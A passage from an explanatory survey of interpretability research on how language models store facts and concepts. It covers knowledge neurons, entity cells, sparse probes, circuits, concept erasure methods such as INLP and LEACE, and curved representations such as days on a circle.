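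In BERT, setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Some drop was almost certain, because the score used to select these neurons already measures the effect of setting them to zero. But the correct answer kept about 71 percent of its original probability without them, so much of its support must come from elsewhere in the model.

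A test on new text provides more independent evidence. The knowledge neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a web sentence that calls Dublin the capital, but −0.30 on one that only mentions enjoying Dublin as a famed Irish city. The neurons were apparently responding to more than the names of the city and country.

Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts by changing the write vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase an entire relation, they set the write vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on that relation and raised it by 1.1 percent on others. For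 work locations, perplexity on other relations rose by 10.1 percent. A few neurons can thus have a strong and fairly specific influence on a fact, but most of the attempted edits failed.

### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong because the noun is plural. In BERT, the search returned one neuron for "these" and "those" and a different one for "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search had not used them. By the measures Dai and colleagues used, these grammatical patterns were about as localized as facts, and their neurons were in the same upper layers.

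However, zeroing the neurons rarely changed which word the model preferred. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 94.8 percent on one set of sentences and by less on three others. The procedure was also unreliable for facts. Niu and colleagues cite another team's tests, in which it changed the model's answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The plural neuron doesn't follow grammatical rules exactly either. Silencing it made the word "scattered" less likely, even though "scattered" is also correct with singular nouns ("scattered rioting"), because it is more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", which reflect how often words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

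Their experiments show that the search finds neurons that make particular words more likely, whether because of a fact or a rule of grammar. It is less clear that they show facts are stored elsewhere, because a weight that makes "Dublin" likely after "The capital of Ireland is" would, by most definitions of storage, be part of how the model stores that fact.

Niu and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring an edit to carry over to equivalent statements. They tested ROME, a later method that rewrites an MLP's weight matrix. One edit changed GPT-2 XL's recommendation for a toothache to a lawyer, but its recommendation for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. ROME nearly always changed the targeted answer, but it did much worse on synonyms and reversed statements. This suggests that the edits are tied to particular wordings. It doesn't show where the original knowledge was stored, because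 an edit can override a fact for one wording without changing most of what the model stores about it.

### How few neurons are enough to read a concept

Another way to study neurons is to choose a property of the text and find how few neurons are needed to predict it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with sparse probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons from a layer. The researchers trained these probes for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

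"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports strong evidence of superposition in the early layers, where the model has to recognize phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons distinguished this phrase almost perfectly from other phrases containing "social" or "security", but on a wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. This can work because each neuron responds to a different set of phrases. If "social security" is the only phrase in all three sets, it produces the largest sum.

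In theory, a neuron should be able to help recognize many phrases with little interference, because only one phrase of a given length can end at each token. Gurnee and colleagues found large input weight vectors and strongly negative biases in about the first quarter of layers, as they would expect if neurons there recognized many phrases in superposition.

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, but this can easily miss this sharing. For one early neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples would probably call it a German neuron, but it also responds to "prime factors".

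Middle layers seem to have more specialized neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found one that is active almost only on French text, and another that responds to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model and by 0.2 percent in the largest. Larger models may have several neurons that indicate French, or they may rely less on any such signal. Removing one neuron cannot distinguish between these explanations.

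Probes for facts about people found single neurons that indicate someone's gender or whether they are alive. Neurons that seemed to identify athletes in a particular sport actually responded to words about that sport in general, and the one for hockey players appears to be a neuron for Canada. These neurons represent categories that many people share, so they don't show that the model has a neuron for each person or fact. Single neurons for factual properties appeared only in large enough models, while parts of speech took about the same number of neurons at every model size.

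The number of neurons a probe needs, k, is not enough to tell how a model represents a feature. If a probe for living female soccer players needs three neurons, the model may be using superposition, or it may have separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A small k also doesn't show whether other neurons carry the same information. If five neurons each identify French perfectly, a probe needs only one of them. And because a probe reads the activations without changing them, it cannot show that the model uses the neurons it selects.

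### How many neurons a task needs

Arora and colleagues address the question of use by looking for a circuit, meaning a set of components that is enough to produce a behavior. Their main task is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They measure how strongly the model prefers the correct verb and test each candidate set of neurons in two ways:

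- Faithfulness is the share of this preference that remains when every neuron outside the set takes its average activation. It should be close to 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when the neurons inside the set take their average activations instead. Despite the name, it should be close to 0, because the rest of the network should be unable to do the task without them.

In a model with roughly 459,000 neurons, about 200 come close to both targets. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and it leaves out attention heads, which move the information about the subject to where the model needs it. Still, the completeness result is strong evidence that there aren't many other neurons that could take over the task. It also helps explain why Niu and colleagues could shift probabilities with one or two neurons but rarely change the outcome, although they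 used a different model and form of agreement.

The count depends partly on how researchers rank neurons. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, the technique behind the knowledge neuron score. They then switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that match it on the given input. With RelP they needed fewer neurons in the same model, so 200 is best read as an upper limit on how many neurons the task needs by this measure.

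The choice of basis could produce the hundredfold gap in circuit size, described earlier, between neuron activations and MLP outputs. If only one neuron in a layer matters for the task, the circuit needs one unit when counted in activations. But that neuron's write vector usually has weight on many output coordinates. If it resembles a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream, preserving 90 percent of its squared length takes about 1,800 coordinates. When several neurons matter, their write vectors share coordinates, so the ratio for a whole circuit is smaller.

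The data also fit Arora and colleagues' hypothesis about the privileged basis. The scores of neuron activations vary more and include more extreme values, so a few account for much of the effect. The gap was about as large in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Agreement is a general rule, so studying it reveals little about how a model stores an arbitrary fact. Arora and colleagues examined facts in a separate case study, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas, one for naming a capital and one for answering "Austin".

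Researchers tested the groups of neurons by multiplying their activations by a chosen factor. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the capital-naming group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

This is good evidence that a few neurons can control a step in recalling a fact. It is weaker evidence about how many neurons the fact involves, because changing a neuron's activation can show that the neuron has influence but not that the chosen group is sufficient. The capital-naming neuron also works across many states, so it cannot by itself specify that the capital of Texas is Austin. One of the three neurons in the "Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", so it does not appear to be reserved for the city.

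### Cells for Barack Obama and Paris

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present better candidates for grandmother cells. They looked for neurons tied to a particular entity, such as a person or place, regardless of what is asked about it, and they call these neurons entity cells.

Their search covers 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. It uses prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and records the activation of every neuron at the last token of the name. They convert each activation to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts. The stability score of a neuron is then

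S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where both statistics are taken over the prompts about one entity. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, it scores 200. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

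Yona and colleagues applied this to seven models and got their clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The search covered all 28 layers, but 99 percent of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The top neuron for Barack Obama was usually the same one when they misspelled or rephrased the name. The top neuron for Paris was the same in several scripts. A version of the model further trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

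The score has two weaknesses as a test for grandmother cells. It uses only two prompts per entity, so some of the roughly 530,000 neurons could score highly just because their two values happen to be close. It also compares the entity with generic text rather than with other entities, so a neuron can score highly without responding only to that entity. Madrid and the soccer club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

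Yona and colleagues suppressed these neurons to test whether the model uses them. Multiplying the activation of the Obama cell by −3 reduced a measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression substantially impaired recall about the corresponding entity without disrupting the model more generally.

A neuron can pass the test without being necessary for recall, because multiplying its activation by −3 does more than remove it. Removal would set the activation to zero, but a negative factor reverses the vector the neuron writes. Suppose a neuron supplies a quarter of the signal along that direction and other components supply the rest. Removing the neuron would leave three quarters of the signal, which might be enough for normal recall. Multiplying its activation by −3 would cancel the signal entirely. The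 test therefore shows that the neuron's direction matters to recall about the entity, but other neurons may write along the same direction.

In the second experiment, Yona and colleagues tested whether activating a cell can stand in for the name. They replaced the name in each question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They then put an average vector for entities in the residual stream at X and activated the cell they had found for the missing entity. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. For the 131 entities that passed the suppression test, the model succeeded on 109 of 262 questions when the name was included. On those 109 questions, activating the right cell succeeded 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for the average vector alone and 1.8 percent for activating a different entity's cell.

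Activating one neuron produced at least one success for 41 of the 79 entities, and activating the five top-ranked neurons raised this only to 42. Since nothing in the prompt identifies the person, the single-neuron result is strong evidence that one neuron can give a model access to its stored knowledge about someone.

The result has three important qualifications. The average vector already marks X as an entity for later layers, so the neuron only has to specify which one. The researchers also tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the difference between the neuron's usual activation and its average, and reported the best. A fixed strength would be a stricter test and would probably give a lower success rate. Finally, the entities are unusually popular. In the toy models described earlier, the most important features got their own neurons while others shared, so theory predicts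 dedicated neurons for popular entities, but a village or a minor politician may well have none.

The effect is also much weaker in other models. In OLMo-7B, 37 cells passed the suppression test, and 23 of those also passed an injection test. In OpenLLaMA-7B, the counts were 33 and 12. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B each had 40 cells that passed the first test, but only 5 of those passed the second. The top neurons in these four models were also spread over more layers and tended to be deeper. Suppressing the Obama cell in OLMo impaired recall about Trump as well. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain some of this, but they haven't tested it. So far, the evidence for entity cells is strong in only one model, and in the others they explain recall only partly at best.

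### When the neurons don't make sense

In 2023, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or football, and largely failed. For athletes with two-token names, they found that the first two attention layers combine the first name and surname, and MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combination into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. They could not trace this step to particular neurons or even to one layer.

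"Fact Finding" tested two simple explanations of how a model recalls an athlete's sport. The first was that individual neurons recognize a full name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and write the sport directly. This failed because the neurons that wrote the sport already received inputs that depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons must have begun combining them. The second was that the early layers give each name an arbitrary code and the later layers look up the sport for each code. A probe for the sport should then do no better than chance until the lookup begins, but its accuracy improved gradually through the layers.

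The researchers concluded that there may be little more to find. The links between names and sports are arbitrary, and there is no particular reason for training to arrange them in a way that people can follow. The researchers also had only 1,500 facts to explain the behavior of about 50,000 neurons, which may have been too few to reveal a pattern.

This negative result and the finding of entity cells in Qwen can both be true, even though both concern early MLPs. The DeepMind researchers tried to explain how the weights compute an athlete's sport from the name, whereas a neuron can pass the tests for an entity cell without anyone knowing how the earlier layers activate it. Most of the 1,500 athletes are also presumably less famous than Barack Obama.

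### Routing or storage

A neuron can change the answer to a question without containing the information in the answer. For example, it might control how strongly the model expresses information already in the residual stream. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that knowledge neurons do this, at least in the final MLP of GPT-2 small, and calls it routing, as opposed to storage.

Balogh identifies 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as a readable routing system. Seven of them are active on most ordinary text. On average, the MLP raises the probability of the correct next token when four or fewer are active on a token, and lowers it when five or more are.

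To test the knowledge neuron idea, Balogh applied the attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these belonged to the routing group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If each neuron stored a particular fact, prompts about Paris, Jupiter and gold should not share so many neurons. Setting the 20 neurons to zero also raised the probability of the correct answer, by 8 percentage points on average.

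The experiment is a weaker test of the original claim than it may appear. Dai and colleagues kept about four neurons per fact, all of which recurred across phrasings, and found almost no overlap between relations in BERT. The experiment instead took the top 20 neurons from one layer, which makes it more likely to include neurons that affect nearly every prompt. The increase in probability is also surprising, because silencing a single neuron with a positive attribution score should lower the probability. The ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons may interact when all 20 are silenced together. Balogh acknowledges that the results for BERT could still reflect storage.

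Results also depend on which layer is studied. In the capital-city prompts that Lv and colleagues traced through GPT-2 small, the capital already ranked above the country before the final layer, so the last MLP had little left to retrieve. Balogh makes a similar point and accepts earlier evidence that MLPs in the middle of a network promote correct answers. Balogh also found no comparable routing system in the other 11 layers.

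"Routing" may suggest more control than the experiments show, even in the final layer. Balogh singles out one neuron as a sign that the layer is handling an unusual token, but setting that neuron to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1 percent. The routing description summarizes which neurons are active together, and Balogh says it is diagnostic, not causal.

Routing and storage predict different results when the prompt lacks the information needed for the answer. A neuron that only amplifies an existing signal should then have nothing to amplify. The entity-cell experiment comes close to this test because the letter X doesn't identify anyone. Activating the right cell still often led to a correct answer, which is hard to explain as amplification alone. The cell's write vector must carry enough information for later layers to tell one entity from another.

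But that information may only identify the entity, with facts such as Obama's spouse and birthplace stored in later MLPs. Alternatively, as in the geometric account described earlier, the vector for Obama may already contain a component for each of his attributes, and later layers would only select the one needed to answer the question. Both arrangements would pass the injection test, because the later layers still operate as usual when the cell is activated. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* favors something like the first, describing the cells as access points to factual circuits that may themselves be distributed.

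## What probing shows about the number of directions a concept uses

A concept may have its own direction in the residual stream without having its own neuron. To find such directions, researchers train probes on whole activation vectors instead of a few chosen neurons. The number of directions a concept needs doesn't depend on the choice of axes, unlike the number of coordinates a direction involves, so it could reflect something about the model. But it depends a great deal on the counting method. For gender in one set of word vectors, published counts range from one direction to hundreds.

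### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They found that the term covers claims of very different strength. One clear counterexample would refute the strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, but almost nothing could refute the weak version, that some features are directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

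Even for a single binary concept, such as male versus female, "linear" can mean several things. The differences between matched pairs ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") might all lie in one small subspace, a linear probe might be able to measure the concept, or adding a vector to the activations might change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the last property as the condition that moving along the direction must raise the model's probability that the attribute is present. Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that these properties coincide if angles are measured suitably, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proof applies only to a model's last layer. Park and colleagues also reported that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. Later work weakened that finding by showing that random vectors in such high-dimensional spaces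 are nearly perpendicular anyway.

Whether a concept looks linear can depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT-style model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent in a middle layer. A piece's color depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which color that player has. Changing either one flips the piece's color, and a linear probe cannot combine two inputs in that way.

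In the survey's most relevant entry on factual knowledge, researchers found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B had linear representations for relations whose two sides often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and CEO. The pair "France" and "Paris" may therefore be one of the easier cases.

### Two kinds of direction, and a check on the probe

There are two standard ways to extract a direction for a binary concept. The difference-in-means method averages the activations h of the examples in each class and takes the difference between the averages:

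v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

A logistic probe instead learns a weight vector w and an offset b, so that

P(concept present) = σ(w·h + b)

gives the correct labels as much probability as possible. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the direction is w scaled to length one. The first method finds how the average activation moves when the concept is present. The second finds the best direction for telling the classes apart, which usually means giving less weight to noisy coordinates. The two directions are often different.

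An accurate probe doesn't necessarily reveal much about the model, since a flexible classifier with enough training data can learn the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe to predict random tags, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same tag wherever it appeared. A probe can only succeed at this control task by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags.

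A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, which could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorizing.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this control doesn't resemble language. A word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal solution to the control is a lookup table. The comparison therefore measures how easily a probe can memorize words, but memorization may not be the shortcut that matters in another experiment.

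Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

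### One direction or two

One way to count a concept's directions is to remove them one at a time. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced the best-known version, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, removes each activation's component along the classifier's weight vector, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing the most common class. The number of rounds seems to equal the number of directions.

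A small example shows the problem with this. Suppose activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and two equally common classes have average activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class, the coordinates have independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1 in x₁ and 4 in x₂.

The best probe weights each coordinate by its difference in means divided by its noise variance, which gives the score 4x₁ + x₂. This score averages 5 in one class and −5 in the other, with a variance of 16 × 1 + 4 = 20. Each average is 5/√20, or 1.12, standard deviations from the threshold at zero, so the probe is right 87 percent of the time.

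Removing the probe's direction leaves only the perpendicular one, along which the value is x₁ − 4x₂. The two class averages of this value are −3 and 3, and its variance within each class is 1 + 16 × 4 = 65, so each average is 3/√65 = 0.37 standard deviations from zero. A new probe is therefore right 64.5 percent of the time. INLP removes this direction too, which leaves none, and returns a count of two.

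If we instead remove the direction along which the class averages differ, (1, 1), only x₁ − x₂ remains. Its average is zero in both classes, so a new probe is right 50 percent of the time. By this method the concept has one direction, and the other is left unchanged for whatever else the network uses it for.

The example contains one concept, and its whole effect on the activations is a shift along (1, 1). INLP finds a second direction only because the best probe leans away from that shift toward x₁, where there is less noise. Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves part of the shift behind.

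### Why one direction always suffices

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess on any convex loss exactly when every class has the same average activation. Convex losses include the cross-entropy used to train logistic probes.

For the first half of the proof, if the classes have the same average activation, any linear score w·h + b also has the same average in each class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss within each class is at least the loss at the average score. Replacing every score with the common average therefore cannot increase the loss, so no linear probe does better than the best constant guess. For the other half, if the class averages differ, a small step from the best constant guess toward a score that follows the difference lowers the cross-entropy, so some linear probe does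 better than any constant guess.

Making a concept undetectable to every linear probe only requires making the average activation equal across classes. Two classes have one difference between their averages, so removing one direction is always enough. With V classes, the differences span at most V − 1 dimensions, and fewer if the averages lie in a smaller subspace.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. In the example, it uses the best probe's direction to estimate how much of the concept is present, which gives (4x₁ + x₂)/5, and subtracts that multiple of (1, 1), the direction of the difference in means. The average squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for deleting the component along (1, 1). LEACE therefore distinguishes the direction a feature is read along from the direction it is written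 in, a distinction that also determined interference in the theory of superposition.

The theorem holds for any binary label, including one the model does not represent. It therefore guarantees that one direction is enough to erase a binary concept linearly, so that result does not show that the concept is one-dimensional. For a concept with V values, the number of dimensions is informative only if it is below V − 1.

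Linear erasure can also leave information about a concept behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples usefully after erasure makes the class means equal. For instance, suppose a score is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average zero, but the second scores higher 90 percent of the time. Erasure across a whole dataset also doesn't guarantee erasure within each subset. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender could be linearly unreadable across a set of biographies but still readable among the nurses. Nor does linear erasure guarantee that nonlinear probes can't read the concept.

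### The same data, counted both ways

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers. They used 7,500 male-associated words, 7,500 female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, about chance, while a small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent. The researchers concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

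Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated these experiments but removed the differences between class averages. They needed one projection for two classes, or two projections when they included the neutral words, whereas INLP typically takes 10 to 15 rounds. INLP had also changed the word vectors in other ways, such as improving their scores on a word similarity test. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after their own. Removing any other directions would therefore do much of what removing the extra INLP directions did, which is a good reason not to count the extra directions as part of gender.

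The difference is even larger for parts of speech in BERT. Belrose and colleagues used 18 tags, so by the theorem, at most 17 dimensions need to be removed, and LEACE removed 17. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

The number of directions a concept "occupies" depends on how they are counted, so a claim about that number should name the operation used. Linear probes may be able to use many directions one after another, even when removing a few directions is enough to prevent any linear probe from recovering the concept.

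### Harmfulness, reasoning and arithmetic

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each for a different kind of harmful request, such as employment scams or racial hate. For each kind, they used ten harmful prompts and, as the safe comparison, ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They applied the probes mainly to the outputs of the attention layers. They then calculated the effective rank of the 55 weight vectors, the smallest number of directions that captures a chosen share, here 95 percent, of the vectors' total squared length. It was one in every layer but the second to last.

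The 55 probes were therefore nearly parallel. If the vectors had equal lengths and the same cosine c with one another, the main direction would capture (1 + 54c)/55 of the total, so 95 percent corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95. The model may well have a general direction for harmful requests, but all the probes contrast their category with instructions from the same dataset. A difference in style between the sources would push every probe the same way, even if the model represented each kind of harm separately. The probes' accuracy averaged 90 percent on held-out examples from the original datasets but 65 percent on other datasets, so they had probably learned some of these differences.

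Shah and colleagues next removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe for the same category, which was also highly accurate. They suggest that each category may be represented nonlinearly. However, the new probes are also linear, and the two-class example shows how a second linear probe can succeed when the concept is a single shift. Removing the difference in class averages would be a better test for a second direction. By the theorem, no linear probe could then beat a constant guess on the data used for the removal, so if a nonlinear probe succeeded, that would be evidence of nonlinear structure.

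*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) reports that a single direction classified prompts as accurately as a probe using every dimension. Half of the 400 prompts were math problems and half were factual questions, and the two sets had similar length distributions. In Qwen3-0.6B, whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, the difference-in-means direction at the best layer classified 99.75 percent of the prompts correctly, as did a logistic probe with access to all the dimensions.

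The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a logistic probe for two classes also computes only one projection, w·h, and its 1,024 weights specify a single direction. The result does show that the difference in means worked as well as the best direction a probe could learn, which it doesn't in the two-class example. The direction may mostly track vocabulary, since a classifier that used only word frequencies was right 96 percent of the time.

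Researchers can count directions more carefully in arithmetic because they can list every intermediate quantity. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B problems such as "23 × 17 =" and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign. They examined 108 concepts, including the digits of each number, the carries and the size of the answer, at five layers in each model. They averaged the activations for each value of a concept and found the main directions along which these averages vary. They kept a direction only if it was stronger than 99 percent of its counterparts in 1,000 versions of the data with shuffled labels.

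By this test, 89 percent of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept were decodable, and the median number of directions was nine. The count partly reflects how many values a concept has, because the test can find at most V − 1 directions for a concept with V values. That maximum is nine for a digit and one for a yes-or-no property, such as whether the answer is even.

The probe directions left much of the structure in the activations undescribed. In the addition problems, variation along the strongest remaining direction was on average six to eight times the level expected from noise, and up to 27 times in some cases. A successful probe can therefore miss most of the structure in the activations. The leftover structure could represent anything else about the problem, so it doesn't show that the concept extends beyond its probe directions.

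Concepts also shared directions. Between 78 and 91 percent of concept pairs had subspaces that were closer together than expected by chance. Part of this overlap comes from the arithmetic. In 23 × 17, multiplying the last digits gives 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer (1) and the carry (2). A probe for one of these quantities can therefore succeed by detecting another.

To separate a concept's own curve from one inherited from related concepts, Kumar and colleagues fitted a curve to the concept's activations, removed the directions of related concepts they had listed in advance, and fitted the curve again. If the evidence for the curve grew, they classed it as the concept's own, and otherwise as inherited. They classed only 19 percent of 1,330 cases as the concept's own. Some quantities were almost certain to be classed as inherited. For example, each value of the answer's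 last digit corresponds to a group of values of the product of the factors' last digits, so the average activations for the answer's last digit lie in the space spanned by the average activations for that product. The classification depends on which related concepts the researchers listed, and it is most useful as a warning that "the direction for the carry" may be a direction for something else.

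### Days on a circle

A concept with more than two values does not have to lie along a single direction, even if linear probes decode it perfectly. In the best-known case, Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on one circle and the months on another. Lee and colleagues count this as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

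Suppose the average activations for the seven days lie evenly around a circle in some plane of the residual stream. No single direction can preserve their arrangement, because projecting a circle onto a line brings its two sides together. If Monday is at one end of the line, Tuesday and Sunday land on the same point. Turning the line slightly gives every day its own point, but Tuesday is still closer to Sunday than to Wednesday. A linear probe can still read the days easily, because it has one weight vector per day. If each vector points from the center to its own day, the right day always has the highest score. All seven vectors lie in the same plane, so the concept has two dimensions, although seven values could have required six. The theorem doesn't guarantee this lower number, so it is a discovery about the model.

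The circle also shows how linear erasure can miss information. To hide only whether the day is Monday, we remove the direction from the center of the circle to Monday, because Monday's average differs from the average of the other days along that direction. Monday and the average of the other days are then both at zero on the one remaining axis, as the theorem requires. However, Monday is the only individual day at zero, so a probe that can test for values close to zero will still identify it.

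Researchers have found other curved representations since. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that several models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for size with a circle for the repeating last digit. Kumar and colleagues compared six candidate shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, and penalized those that fit only because they are more flexible. In all 338 cases where the evidence strongly favored one exact shape, that shape was either a torus or what they call a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number. The method compares only these six shapes, so a better description may exist. All of these curves fit inside low-dimensional linear subspaces (a ribbon needs at most five dimensions). They therefore contradict the claim that each concept is one direction, but not the claim that each concept occupies a small subspace.

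A relation between concepts can also look more or less linear depending on the subspace in which it is measured. If "capital of" is a fixed offset, then Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this in Llama-2-7b. With raw hidden states, the nearest neighbor of the result was the right word 47 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 80 percent when they first transformed the hidden states with the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words rather than their spelling. It remained high when they kept only the 256 strongest of the transformation's 4,096 dimensions. The other information in hidden states, such as spelling and grammar, apparently obscures the offset when all dimensions count equally.

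### Directions that fail on new data

A direction should count toward a concept's total only if it tracks the concept itself, not something that happens to correlate with it in the dataset. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested this with singular and plural subjects. In 95 percent of their training examples, singular subjects were simple phrases such as "The grandfather" and plural subjects had a relative clause, so a method could do well by detecting the clause and ignoring number. They then varied this correlation in the test data.

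In layer 10 of GPT-2, the difference-in-means direction was 93.3 percent accurate when the test data had the same correlation between number and relative clauses as the training data, 50 percent when there was no correlation, and 6 percent when it was reversed. A direction that detected only the relative clause would score 95, 50 and 5 percent, so this one contained almost no information about number. A logistic probe did slightly better on the last two tests, scoring 93.2, 56.6 and 19.2 percent. On data with the original correlation, both looked like good directions for number.

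The researchers' method, CARE, fits a direction common to both sentence types, plus a perpendicular correction for each type. The common direction alone scored 84.5 percent when the correlation was reversed, so GPT-2 represents number in a form that carries over between sentence types. The method helped less in other cases. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the common direction for harmful requests, with direct and disguised requests as the two contexts, scored only 44.5 percent under reversal.

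Such failures may occur because the direction picked up something that merely accompanies the concept, as in the GPT-2 case, or because the model represents the concept differently in different contexts. In the second case, fitting a single direction discards part of the concept. Karlekar and colleagues can distinguish these explanations in artificial data by swapping the corrections between contexts, which lowers accuracy only if the corrections carry information about the concept.

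Further training can also change a concept's direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on math problems. New probes still separated the math and factual prompts perfectly, but the two models' difference-in-means directions had an average cosine of only 0.45. The change was large, but the directions were still much more similar than random directions in 1,024 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Anyone who monitors a model with a fixed direction would need to recheck it after each round of training.

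### What can be decoded and what the model uses

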